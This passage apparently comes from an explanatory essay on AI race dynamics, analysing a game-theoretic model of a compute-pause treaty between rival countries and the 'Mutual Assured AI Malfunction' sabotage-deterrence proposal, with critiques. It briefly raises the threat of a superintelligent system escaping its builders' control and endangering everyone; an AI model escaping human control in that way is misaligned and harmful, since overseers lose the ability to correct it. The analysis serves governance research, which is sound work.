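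- A country loses something important as soon as its rival passes its frozen level of capability. But in the main example, a leader that waited out all 36 months would still complete the takeoff period first, 3.6 months after restarting. If only finishing first matters, the follower can't win by cheating.
- The countries would share control equally after a race. If the leader expected 55 per cent, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would end at month 10.8.
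- The follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement could end at month 12.4.
- Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and letting them in costs money but reveals no secrets that weaken a country's security.
- Governments can't influence how fast compute grows, and neither country renegotiates.

The agreement also needs a believable threat to restart. A leader that catches its rival cheating must prefer racing to waiting, and it may not if a race would probably kill everyone. Gan sets the values in the game by assuming a 40 per cent risk from a race, but the simulated risk is 80 per cent. When Gan uses the simulated risks instead, the leader would rather keep waiting at first, so nothing deters cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is then possible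 until month 10.4. Governments that fully believed the warnings about AI would therefore need some way to punish cheating other than racing.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

One possible punishment is to disrupt the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence in which countries threaten to sabotage any AI project that could give a rival dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because they fear retaliation.

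The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a country building superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system. If it kept control, it could undermine their security, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and the threat alone might be enough to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend this idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage.

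Sabotage could solve the problem of the leader that is afraid to restart, since a country can disrupt a rival's project without racing. But it still has to discover the project in time, and growing compute leaves it less time each year. Detection is easier in nuclear deterrence, because a missile attack is obvious, while a secret training run looks much like ordinary computing. Sabotage may also only delay a project, and governments may disagree about which projects are dangerous enough to justify it.

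*The Jackpot Jinx* argues that the threats wouldn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, and that uncertainty would make miscalculation more likely. *Superintelligence Strategy A Pragmatic Path to Doom* compares the proposed system to a hot war and objects that Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a moratorium as "aspirational, but not a viable plan". But the two approaches could complement each other. Fear of sabotage could push governments towards a treaty, and a treaty could reduce the danger of miscalculation by stating in advance what counts as cheating and how the other side may respond.
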